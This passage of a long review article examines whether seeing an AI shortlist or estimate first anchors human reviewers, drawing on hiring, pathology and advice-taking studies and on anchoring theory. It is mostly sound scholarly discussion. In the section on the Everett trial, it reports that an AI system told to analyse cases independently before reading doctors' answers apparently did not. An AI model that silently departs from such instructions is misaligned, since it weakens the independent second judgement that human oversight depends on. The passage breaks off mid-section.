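# Does seeing an AI shortlist first anchor the human reviewer? Order effects in hiring and in the oversight of AI

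## What does it mean for an AI shortlist to anchor a reviewer?

When a recruiter at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, opens a new vacancy, she first sees 100 CVs that a recommender system has picked from a database of more than 180,000. She looks through some of them, marks a few people to contact, and then runs her own searches with keywords and filters until she has the 15 to 25 candidates the company asks for. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 27 months of this workflow in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. Recruiters can skip the list, and for more than a third of the vacancies studied, they went straight to searching.

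In many organisations, an AI system now selects a set of items from a larger pool (job candidates, possible diagnoses, payments that look like fraud), and a person checks the set, chooses from it or adds to it. The set is a shortlist, whether or not it is ranked, and the person is the reviewer. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that seeing a number or an answer can pull people's later judgements towards it, even when it is irrelevant. They call this anchoring, and the worry is that AI shortlists do the same to reviewers.

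The list could anchor the recruiter at two stages, which Kaya and Bogers call "AI oversight" and "Post-AI oversight". First she judges the 100 people on the list, and she may contact someone because the system put him there. Later she searches the database, and the list may influence what she looks for among the people it left out. An effect at one stage does not imply an effect at the other, though discussions of anchoring often treat the two as one. She could judge the list much too generously and then search as though she had never seen it. She could also reject nearly everyone on it and still choose search keywords based on the typical candidate it showed her. An experiment with one case, one recommendation and one answer can only test for anchoring at the first stage. The Danish data cover both stages, and women were better represented among the people recruiters found after the list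 than among those they took from it.

### Who goes first

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two workflows. In an AI-first workflow, the person sees the recommendation and then decides whether to accept it. In a human-first workflow, the person must make a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation, and may then revise it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial with doctors, calls nearly the same workflows "AI-as-first-opinion" and "AI-as-second-opinion".

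Many real systems follow neither order strictly, because they show the case and the AI's output together. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares a "serial" workflow, in which physicians reach a diagnosis and then review the AI's suggestions, with a "concurrent" one, in which the AI's input arrives while they are still reasoning. This report counts simultaneous display as AI-first, because the reviewer has recorded nothing before the AI's output appears. She may have formed an opinion in the first few seconds, but nobody else can recover it afterwards, and she probably can't either.

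Le and colleagues classify several designs as human-first, including one that shows the recommendation only on request and one that makes the person wait 30 seconds for it. Both may well get people to think for themselves, but neither produces a recorded judgement, so both are AI-first under the stricter rule. The optional list at Jobindex is AI-first for the same reason.

### Effects that are easy to mistake for anchoring

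Anchoring pulls a judgement towards what the person saw earlier, while a contrast effect pushes it away. If the shortlist is full of excellent engineers, anchoring on their quality would make the next engineer in the database look better than she would alone, and contrast would make her look worse. Contrast is well documented in hiring without any AI. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski used large-scale data from real admission and hiring interviews in which candidates were assigned to evaluators and time slots more or less at random. Evaluators rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were better, and the candidate immediately before mattered most. Anchoring and contrast are both order effects, meaning differences in judgement that come only from the sequence in which people see the same information. Because they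 work in opposite directions, they can cancel out, so both may be present even when a study finds that a shortlist has no average effect.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, regardless of when the reviewer sees it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate available. Wrong AI estimates overturned initially correct assessments at a rate of about 7%. These reversals are failures of checking, but the study could not test the effect of order because every expert went through the same sequence.

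Carry-over is an effect of AI output on judgements the person makes later, about other items or without the AI. It could appear in the recruiter's own searches after she has closed the list. In the best-known demonstration, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants did a simulated medical classification task with help from a biased AI and kept making its errors after the help stopped.

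Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give one form of carry-over an exact definition, which they call the skilling effect. Write *Y*ₜ for the outcome of a person's decision at time *t*. The skilling effect is then the average of

*Y*ₜ(AI on every decision before *t*, none at *t*) − *Y*ₜ(no AI at any point).

Neither group has the AI at time *t*, so any difference must come from earlier exposure to it. Researchers rarely measure such effects. In Wang and Baiocchi's review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 dealt at all with how users' behaviour changes over repeated use.

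The skilling effect can be positive or negative, and justified learning can make it positive. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gave a random half of its clinicians a tool that checks their notes during a visit and shows a red alert for serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study that Penda ran with OpenAI, reports that the share of visits in which the first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. It stayed at 45–50% among the others, for whom the tool ran silently. So the clinicians with the tool were making fewer of the errors it looks for, even before it had flagged anything in that visit.

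Independent physicians graded a sample of the visits without knowing who had the tool. They found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the last diagnosis check was red, against about 21% where it was green. Because the alerts tracked real errors, the carry-over in this case looks like education, and not just clinicians learning to avoid red alerts. A definition of anchoring that counted it as a bias would be a bad one.

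### Agreement with the AI is not yet a bias

Researchers often measure the influence of advice by the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the AI, and 1 would mean she adopted its answer.

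Rosbach and colleagues fitted a related statistical model to their data. The AI's figure had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and they take this to confirm anchoring bias. That conclusion seems premature. As they note, moving about halfway toward a piece of advice is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and people on average move only about 30% of the way.

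The one-half comes from combining two unbiased estimates with independent errors. If the human's error variance is *h* and the AI's is *a*, the weighted average with the smallest expected squared error gives the AI's estimate a weight of *h* / (*h* + *a*). That weight is one half if the two are equally accurate and two thirds if the AI's error variance is half the human's. In the second case, an expert who hardly moved toward the AI's estimate would be making a mistake, but a measure that counts all movement as bias would give her the best score.

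The same problem arises with yes-or-no decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right in 70 of them, but nothing in the files indicates which 70. The best available policy is to follow the AI every time, which means accepting 30 wrong answers. By the usual definition, the reviewer has over-relied 30 times despite doing as well as anyone could.

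*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. It compares this with the reliance of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information, and counts only the excess as over-reliance. It also distinguishes between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. The second loss matters more for someone whose job is to catch an AI's mistakes, and an overall agreement rate doesn't measure it.

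### What evidence of anchoring requires

A better test uses the fact that order should not matter to a sensible reasoner. Suppose a recruiter starts at even odds that a candidate suits the job. The AI recommends suitable candidates three times as often as unsuitable ones, and the candidate's references contain a remark that is half as common among suitable people. The odds become 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5, or a 60% chance. If she reads the references first and sees the recommendation second, she multiplies by ½ and then by 3, and gets 1.5 again. (If the AI had also read the references, the second factor would have to allow for the overlap, but the product would still come out the same in both orders.)

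To show anchoring, a study therefore has to give reviewers the same information in different orders, assign the order at random, and find that their judgments lean towards whatever they saw first. Comparing people who saw the AI's output with people who never did is not enough, because the first group had more information. Random assignment matters because people who choose their own order choose it for reasons that can also affect their judgments. Jobindex recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to open the list, often based on how hard the job looked and its industry, so the vacancies with and without the list differed before anyone saw a CV.

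*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is nearly a model for the test. It asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend. Everyone first read the seller's description. Then a random half saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by some actual reviews, and the rest saw the same kinds of material in the opposite order. Everyone rated the product on five-point scales after each step. The AI summary moved people's attitude to the product about half a point further when it came before the reviews than after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

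However, the half-point change was measured right after the summary appeared, and a sensible reader might also move less for a second source because she already has more to go on. It is more informative to compare where people end up once they have seen everything. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), which recruited 312 people for a study of anchors, looked at the estimates themselves. It divided the distance between a person's estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower number means a stronger pull toward the anchor. This index averaged 0.51 when the anchor came before the relevant information and 0.68 when it came after.

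Everett and colleagues randomised 70 doctors to use a version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers to difficult cases. Overall scores did not differ significantly, at 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. The two groups did not get quite the same information, since the doctors who answered first always saw a synthesis comparing their view with the AI's, while for the others it was optional. The groups could also have made different mistakes and still scored about the same. Even when order does affect a reviewer's judgement, the effect is not necessarily harmful, because being pulled towards an AI that is better than she is may raise her score.

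Anchoring matters more for oversight than the average score suggests. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas without defining adequate supervision. A second judgement is a check only to the extent that it doesn't copy the first. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors and a reviewer working alone would spot 8 of them. If she adopts the AI's answer without really judging in half of all cases, her catch rate (the share of the AI's errors she corrects) drops from 80% to about 40%, and about six errors get through instead of two.

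The AI can also copy the reviewer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering their answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. Having the reviewer answer first can therefore protect the reviewer's independence but lose the AI's if the AI is given the reviewer's answer.

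## What does psychology predict when the AI's answer comes first?

The simplest prediction is that the AI's answer will move the reviewer's judgment towards it, because even a number that everyone knows is random can do that. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

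The anchoring index measures how strong such a pull is:

anchoring index = (median estimate with the high anchor − median estimate with the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

The index for the wheel of fortune is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the two groups answered alike, and 1 means their estimates were as far apart as their anchors. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked a separate group for estimates without an anchor and used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors. In an example from *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles for the length of the Mississippi produced median estimates of 300 and 1,500 miles, which gives an index of 1,200/1,930, or 0.62.

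The index doesn't require a first estimate, so it would work for AI-first review. Researchers could show two groups of recruiters different AI scores for the same candidate and compare the two groups' ratings.

People can also anchor on a figure they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that students multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time and stayed too close to that partial result. A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's output may likewise stay too close to her own first answer.

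### Four explanations of the pull

Psychologists agree much more about the effect than about its cause, and the rival explanations lead to different forecasts for AI.

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor and move away from it only until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a pathologist would find anything between 30% and 55% tumour cells plausible, and the AI proposes 70%. She lowers the figure to 55% and stops. If the AI had proposed 10%, she would have stopped at 30%. If it had proposed 50%, she would have had no reason to change it. On this account, a reviewer partly corrects the AI's implausible errors and leaves its plausible ones unchanged.

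*Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) describes plausible anchors as a problem for this account. It cites an earlier experiment in which people estimated the cost of a house listed at $74,900. Anchors within $9,000 of that price still influenced the estimates, although none of them required adjustment.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the account in another way. They wrote it as a formula in which people move away from the anchor in fixed steps with a pause between steps, so anyone who has to stop early should end up closer to the anchor. If the pathologist moves 5 points every two seconds, she needs six seconds to get from 70 to 55, and a four-second deadline leaves her at 60. They ran four studies with a total of 898 people and published their hypotheses and analysis plans beforehand. In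 one study, the time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, but people anchored about as strongly as before. Across all four, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers would discard the model in its current form, though they think people may still adjust back and forth. If the result carries over to AI review, giving a reviewer a few more seconds per case won't stop her from anchoring on the AI's answer.

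Strack and Mussweiler instead proposed selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines that it is 3,000 miles long and looks for facts that fit, for example that it crosses most of the United States from north to south. Those facts are still fresh in her mind when she gives her own estimate.

If that is right, an anchor should matter only when the facts it brings to mind bear on the next question. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students about the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the same dimension, such as height, but by only 0.24 when one concerned height and the other width. In another experiment, they asked about winter temperatures in the Antarctic and then in Hawaii, and found a contrast effect: a higher anchor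 for the Antarctic led to lower estimates for Hawaii. Both experiments had only eight people per group, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable.

In hiring, selective accessibility means that a recruiter who sees a recommendation looks through the CV for reasons why the candidate would suit the job, and most CVs contain some. An AI that explains its recommendation gives her some of these reasons. The effect should mostly be limited to that candidate and the quality being judged. However, the same facts could also influence what she looks for afterwards, and a very different candidate who comes next might seem worse by contrast. Asking her for reasons against the recommendation should reduce the effect.

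Later studies have weakened the case for the selective accessibility theory. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its central findings. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, Štěpán Bahník asked people to compare an object with an anchor and then name an example from the object's category. The anchors did not bring matching examples to mind. But Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found no anchoring when the final question alone made people think of the same information, as the theory predicts. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified. These failures concern how people estimate quantities, so a recruiter could still read a recommended CV more favourably.

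The third explanation is that the anchor distorts the response scale. After someone thinks about a weight of 5 pounds, 200 pounds sounds like a lot, so she gives a lower estimate of an animal's weight even though she pictures the animal as the same size. An AI match score of 95 would then change the score a recruiter writes down without changing what she thinks of the candidate or whether she phones him. The distortion should be brief, because the next number on the same scale replaces the anchor.

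Bahník (2021) tested this last point in *Anchoring without scale distortion* by having people compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors, all on one scale. Their later estimates for each object still leaned towards that object's anchor, even though they had seen other anchors in between. A shortlist with a score next to every name is much like this experiment, so scale distortion is a poor explanation for any anchoring that shortlists cause.

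Yet independent evidence supports the idea that anchors can change people's estimates without changing their decisions. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found large anchoring effects on estimates of risk, but treatment choices did not differ between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one. Making doctors accountable for their estimates did not reduce the bias. In one of Röseler and colleagues' studies, 60 people saw a grid of the letters b and d for two seconds and chose which of two numbers was closer to the count of b's. A hint such as "more than 15" had no significant effect on their choices, but with 60 participants instead of the planned 100, the study may have missed a small effect. Reviewers mostly make choices, such as whether to call a candidate, so both results suggest that anchoring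 experiments overstate the danger. But the anchors in Brewer and colleagues' study were irrelevant to the treatment, whereas an AI recommendation usually names the choice itself.

The last explanation is that people reasonably take the anchor as a hint. Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of asking one group whether Elvis was older or younger than 45 when he died and another whether he was older or younger than 75. Someone who doesn't know may assume that the questioner chose a number near the truth. This can't explain every anchoring effect, because the wheel of fortune gave no hint. Strack and Mussweiler told participants that their numbers were random, and in a third experiment they got an effect even from absurd anchors, such as a thirteenth-century date for Einstein's first visit to the United States.

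An AI recommendation, however, usually carries information, so reasonable inference could explain much of its influence even if it can't explain the wheel's. That influence should then be stronger when the AI has a better track record and vanish if the reviewer learns that the recommendations are random. Seeing the recommendation first should not change her final judgment. The other three explanations all predict that the AI's answer has some extra influence when it comes first.

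### How well anchoring replicates

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychology experiments with 36 separate samples of participants. Four of the experiments tested anchoring by asking people to estimate the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born per day in the United States. Average answers after high and low anchors differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, and the effect was statistically significant for every question in every sample, a consistency that few findings in psychology match. However, the anchors were deliberately far too high or far too low, and an AI's estimate usually isn't.

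The newest meta-analysis, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers a wider range of experiments. It combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after correcting for journals' preference for positive findings. About 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The effect seems to be weaker when people judge what something is worth to them. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 such studies, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported.

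Schley and Weingarten found weaker effects, or none, for random numbers and for anchors from a different dimension. The weaker effects of random numbers would fit with people partly treating anchors as hints. The published analysis links paying people for accuracy to smaller effects, but the preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes a new experiment with 1,968 people in which payment did not reduce the effect. People who knew more about the subject were less affected, so expert reviewers may be somewhat less susceptible.

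Organisations probably can't select reviewers who resist anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing measures of individual susceptibility are not reliable.

Anchors that people merely happen to see have had little or no detectable effect in replications. A well-known claim was that diners would pay more at a restaurant named Studio 97 than at one named Studio 17. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a replication project with more than 15,000 participants, tested an effect of this kind. According to FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the effect shrank from 0.30 standard deviations in the original study to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias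 Consumers' Price Estimations?*, found no significant effect in three studies, though the standard anchoring task produced its usual effect.

The effect of the AI's answer should therefore depend on what the reviewer does with it. An AI score that a recruiter scrolls past may have no effect on her. But a form that makes her tick "agree" or "disagree" next to each score before giving her own rating reproduces the first half of the classic experiment, in which people had to compare the quantity with the anchor. An organisation might add such a form to make sure that somebody checks the AI's scores.

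### Advice before and after one's own answer

Anchoring researchers find that people give a worthless number too much influence, while researchers who study advice find that people give a useful number too little. In the standard procedure for studying advice, a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze and colleagues, 2015) credits this procedure to Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley (1995), who also varied the order so that some people saw the advice before forming a view.

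Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of advice of about 0.3, meaning that people move about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. A recruiter who expects a vacancy to take 10 weeks to fill and then sees an AI estimate of 20 would settle on 13. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) summarise the research as showing that people often discount advice in favour of their own view and would be more accurate if they didn't.

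The cost of discounting depends on how good the adviser is. If the person's errors and the AI's are again unbiased and independent, with variances *h* and *a*, a final estimate with weight *w* on the advice has an expected squared error of

(1 − *w*)² *h* + *w*² *a*.

With *h* = *a* = 1, giving the AI's advice a weight of 0.3 results in an error of 0.58. The best weight gives 0.50 and ignoring the advice gives 1, so the typical person gets most of the benefit. If the AI's error variance is only half the human's, a weight of 0.3 gives about 0.54 and the best weight gives 0.33. The typical person's error is then 60% larger than it needs to be, and this gap widens as the AI improves.

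When people discount advice, they seem to be anchoring on their own estimate. They made that estimate first, and they know the reasons for it but often not the adviser's reasons. If people anchor on whichever estimate comes first, those who see the advice first should stay close to it.

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, tested the simple anchoring forecast in five studies. Weight of advice can't be calculated for someone who sees the advice first, because they have no earlier estimate, so the researchers counted how many final estimates landed close to the advice. Contrary to the forecast, in all five studies people who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it than people who made their own estimate first and then revised it.

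People who answered first did not ignore the advice. *Some Advice on Advice*, a summary of the same studies by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that they did not move their answers away from good, middle-of-the-road advice, and that bad advice influenced them less than it influenced people who saw the advice first. They were also more accurate overall, although both groups did better than people without advice.

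Both results could arise because people who start from another person's number feel that they have to change it. If the number is good, any change tends to make it worse, and if it is far off, they change it too little. A reviewer who believes that checking an AI's output means editing it would show the same pattern. Röseler and colleagues did not find steady adjustment away from anchors, which is a reason to be cautious about this explanation, but Rader and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on that explanation.

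### When the last item weighs most

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, gives a more general account of order effects. It describes how a person's belief changes as pieces of evidence arrive:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ [*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*].

Here *S*ₖ is her belief, from 0 to 1, after the *k*th piece of evidence. She rates that piece *s*(*x*ₖ), compares the rating with a reference point *R*, and gives the piece a weight *w*ₖ. When she treats evidence as counting for or against a claim, *R* is 0 and *s* runs from −1 to +1.

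The order effects come from the weight. For evidence against the claim, *w*ₖ = α*S*ₖ₋₁, and for evidence in favour, *w*ₖ = β(1 − *S*ₖ₋₁), where α and β, between 0 and 1, measure her sensitivity to each kind. Evidence against the claim therefore lowers her belief more when that belief is strong, and evidence in favour raises it more when it is weak.

Suppose that a recruiter's belief that a candidate suits the job starts at 0.5, and that α and β are both 1. The AI recommends him (+0.6), and his file contains a problem of the same strength (−0.6). If she sees the recommendation first, her belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, and the file then lowers it to 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32. If she reads the file first, her belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20, and the recommendation then raises it to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68. Her final belief is more than twice as high when the recommendation comes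 last, whereas simple anchoring predicts that it would be higher when the recommendation comes first.

In this version of the model, order affects the final belief only when the AI and the file point in different directions, and those are the cases that matter for catching the AI's mistakes. When they agree, with a recommendation worth +0.6 and a file worth +0.4, the reviewer ends at 0.88 in either order. But the recommendation moves her by 0.30 when it comes first and by only 0.18 when it comes second, so the halfway measure in *First Impressions* can't show whether order affects her final belief.

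All this assumes that she updates her belief after each item. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that people who give only one judgement, at the end, often start from the first item and make a single adjustment for everything else. Suppose that the AI's output suggests 0.8, the file suggests 0.2 and the adjustment has a weight of 0.3. With the AI first, she ends at 0.8 + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.62, and with the file first, at 0.38, so the first item now has the most weight.

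The model predicts this second pattern for short, simple sequences. When the material is complex, people tend to work through it piece by piece even if nobody asks for a judgement along the way, and the last item again has the most influence. In very long sequences, attention declines and influence shifts back towards the early items.

The model suggests that human-first review may not limit the AI's influence. A human-first reviewer judges twice, so she updates step by step, and the model gives the AI's answer extra weight because it comes last. An AI-first reviewer of a simple case judges once, at the end, and the model gives the AI's answer extra weight because it came first. The model clearly favours AI-first review only in complex cases, where the extra weight goes to the file, which the reviewer reads last.

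Research on discounting suggests the opposite for human-first review. The people in those studies had committed themselves to an answer, and the worked example leaves out commitment. The model could still fit these findings if sensitivity to the AI's evidence were low enough. That flexibility makes the model hard to refute, and forecasting for a particular workflow requires measuring how sensitive its reviewers are.

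### Predictions for AI-first and human-first review

One example combines the simple anchoring forecast with the research on discounting. A pathologist reviews two samples, each containing 40% tumour cells. In human-first review, she makes her own estimate and then moves it 30% of the way towards the AI's. In AI-first review, she starts from the AI's figure and adjusts until she is within 15 percentage points of what she would have estimated alone.

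| | Her estimate alone | AI's estimate | Final, human-first | Final, AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is badly wrong | 44 | 70 | 51.8 | 59 |
| AI is nearly right | 60 | 42 | 54.6 | 45 |

Answering before she sees the AI's answer cuts the reviewer's error from 19 points to about 12 when the AI is badly wrong, but raises it from 5 points to almost 15 when the AI is nearly right. The order therefore affects whether the final answer reflects more of the AI's mistakes or more of her own, and choosing the better order requires some idea of which of them is more often wrong.

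The other accounts would change the table. If the reviewer is only making reasonable inferences, the two final columns should match. If Rader and colleagues' finding carries over from advice to AI output, the AI-first reviewer will also change good answers, so the 45 in the last row is too optimistic. If Hogarth and Einhorn are right about step-by-step updating, the human-first figures should be closer to the AI's. Experiments with AI advice can distinguish these accounts only if they include cases where the AI is wrong and cases where the reviewer is wrong.

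The second row shows the main risk of human-first review. She adjusts too little from her own 60, just as Tversky and Kahneman's students adjusted too little from their first few multiplications. If selective accessibility is even partly right, she will also have spent the previous minutes gathering reasons for 60.

She may also pass the anchor on. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue that thinking a decision through before asking for advice makes people more likely to mention their own view when they ask, which can anchor the adviser. Their earlier paper, *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), showed that people who mention their view benefit less from averaging the two opinions, because both contain some of the same error. This research is about advice in general, but the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did something similar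 when they pasted their answers into the AI system.

Suppose the pathologist tells the AI that she thinks 60, and its estimate moves halfway towards hers, from 42 to 51. She again moves 30% of the way and ends at 57.3, further from the truth than if she had not told it. The gap between her first estimate and the AI's has also shrunk from 18 points to 9, so she is likely to feel more confident in the worse answer.

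## Does a list already seen change what people look for and choose next?

An anchoring experiment normally ends once participants have answered the question the anchor relates to. But after closing the shortlist, a recruiter still has to think of search terms and decide which of the people she finds are good enough. Anchoring theory explains little about these steps, but psychologists and information scientists have studied similar ones for decades. Newer experiments also test directly whether an AI's errors still affect people after it stops helping them.

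### Thinking of what the list left out

Seeing part of a set can make the rest harder to remember. In 1968, John Brown had people read the names of 25 American states and then write down as many of the 50 as they could. They remembered fewer of the other 25 than people who had read no names. Norman Slamecka reported a similar result that year for words that people had just studied. Those who were given some of the words as hints recalled fewer of the remaining ones.

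Seeing some items from a list can make the others harder to remember, an effect psychologists call part-list cueing. They first dismissed it as an artefact of the procedure, but according to *Self-paced part-list cuing*, it has proved very robust. The cues can impair memory even when people only have to recognise an item. *Part-List Cues Hinder Familiarity but Not Recollection in Item Recognition* found that cues weaken the vague sense of having seen the item before but leave detailed memories intact.

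A recruiter can look up candidates in a database, but she has to think of the search terms herself. If the shortlist is full of people who call themselves project managers, she may find it harder to think of other titles for the same work. People who use the titles she leaves out won't appear in her results.

How long this would last depends on the cause, which researchers still dispute. *Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* describes three possible causes. The hints may keep coming to mind and block the other items, the mind may suppress the other items, or the hints may disrupt the order in which a person would have recalled the items. If the hints only disrupt the order, closing the list should mostly solve the problem, but suppressed items could stay hard to recall for a while.

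*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* explains that hints can also help, especially when people can no longer easily recall the setting in which they learned the material. The list might remind a recruiter who last filled a similar vacancy two years ago of more good search terms than it makes her forget.

Examples also influence what people invent. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked people to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or a mouthpiece. People who saw an example with both features used them more often than people who saw no example, despite the instructions. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation.

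*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) tested whether AI helps people think of ideas that differ from an example they have seen. All 60 participants saw the same example design and then sketched as many ideas of their own as they could. Some worked without support, some used Google's image search and some used an AI image generator. Compared with people without support, those with the image generator reused more of the 14 features the researchers had identified in the example, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original.

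The example in this experiment did not come from the AI, so the result doesn't show that people fixate on AI output more than on anything else. But it suggests how fixation can reinforce itself. Someone who describes the example to an image generator gets more pictures like it. Similarly, a recruiter who searches with keywords from a CV she liked on the shortlist will get more CVs like that one, which will seem to confirm that suitable candidates look like this.

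### Deciding who is good enough

The shortlist may change the standard by which the recruiter judges her search results. Researchers who evaluate search engines face a similar problem when they pay people to rate how relevant each document is to a query. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment by Scholer and colleagues in which people rated 48 documents per topic on a four-point scale. The first documents were highly relevant for some participants, moderately relevant for others and irrelevant for the rest, and then everyone rated the same mixture. People who had started with only irrelevant documents gave higher scores to the later ones. Information scientists call this contrast effect threshold priming.

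Language models also show this effect. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) gave them batches that ended with the same fairly relevant documents but began with either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. The models, which included GPT-4, tended to score the shared documents lower when the batch began with highly relevant ones. If an organisation replaces its second human reviewer with another AI, that AI's standard may therefore shift in the same way.

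The best evidence from hiring comes from Radbruch and Schiprowski, who analysed about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 at a large consulting company. They used ratings by other evaluators to measure how good each candidate was. If the previous candidate had got a yes vote, the next was about 15% less likely to get one in the grant interviews and about 40% less likely at the consulting company. Neither organisation gave its interviewers a quota, so they did not have to make up for an earlier yes. The grant programme tried to reduce the problem by telling interviewers about it, but this did not work.

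Radbruch and Schiprowski think each interview reminds the evaluator of recent and similar ones, which then set the standard for judging it. That would explain why the previous candidate mattered more when the two were alike, for instance in gender or field of study. The effect was weaker for interviews later in the day's sequence and after longer breaks. So if a recruiter takes a coffee break between reading the shortlist and starting her own search, the contrast with the shortlisted candidates might affect her much less.

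With a ranked list, the forecast also depends on how far the reviewer reads. If she reads all 100 CVs from best to worst, she has just seen the weakest ones when she starts to search, so the first people she finds should look good. If she stops after the top ten, the same people should look disappointing. Earlier items also don't always create a contrast with later ones. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) cites studies of sports competitions and televised singing contests that found assimilation, in which a performance benefits from its similarity to a good one before it.

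Contrast can also arise between groups. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) asked evaluators to judge candidates in pools of 25 men and 25 women. It found no discrimination against either gender on average across all pools. But when one gender looked stronger on average in a pool, evaluators treated its members more favourably than equally promising candidates of the other gender. The gap between their initial assessments of strong and weak candidates was 75% larger in pools with unequal groups. A woman could be treated less favourably because the men in her pool look stronger as a group, even if the evaluator has no general preference for men.

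### When an AI's errors outlast its help

The research so far concerns examples and candidates, but an AI also makes judgements, and people may learn from those too. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments in 2023. Participants looked at pictures of fictitious tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided which colour was more common. This supposedly showed whether the patient had a disease. Half the participants also saw a label, "positive" or "negative", that they believed came from an AI. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for all ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

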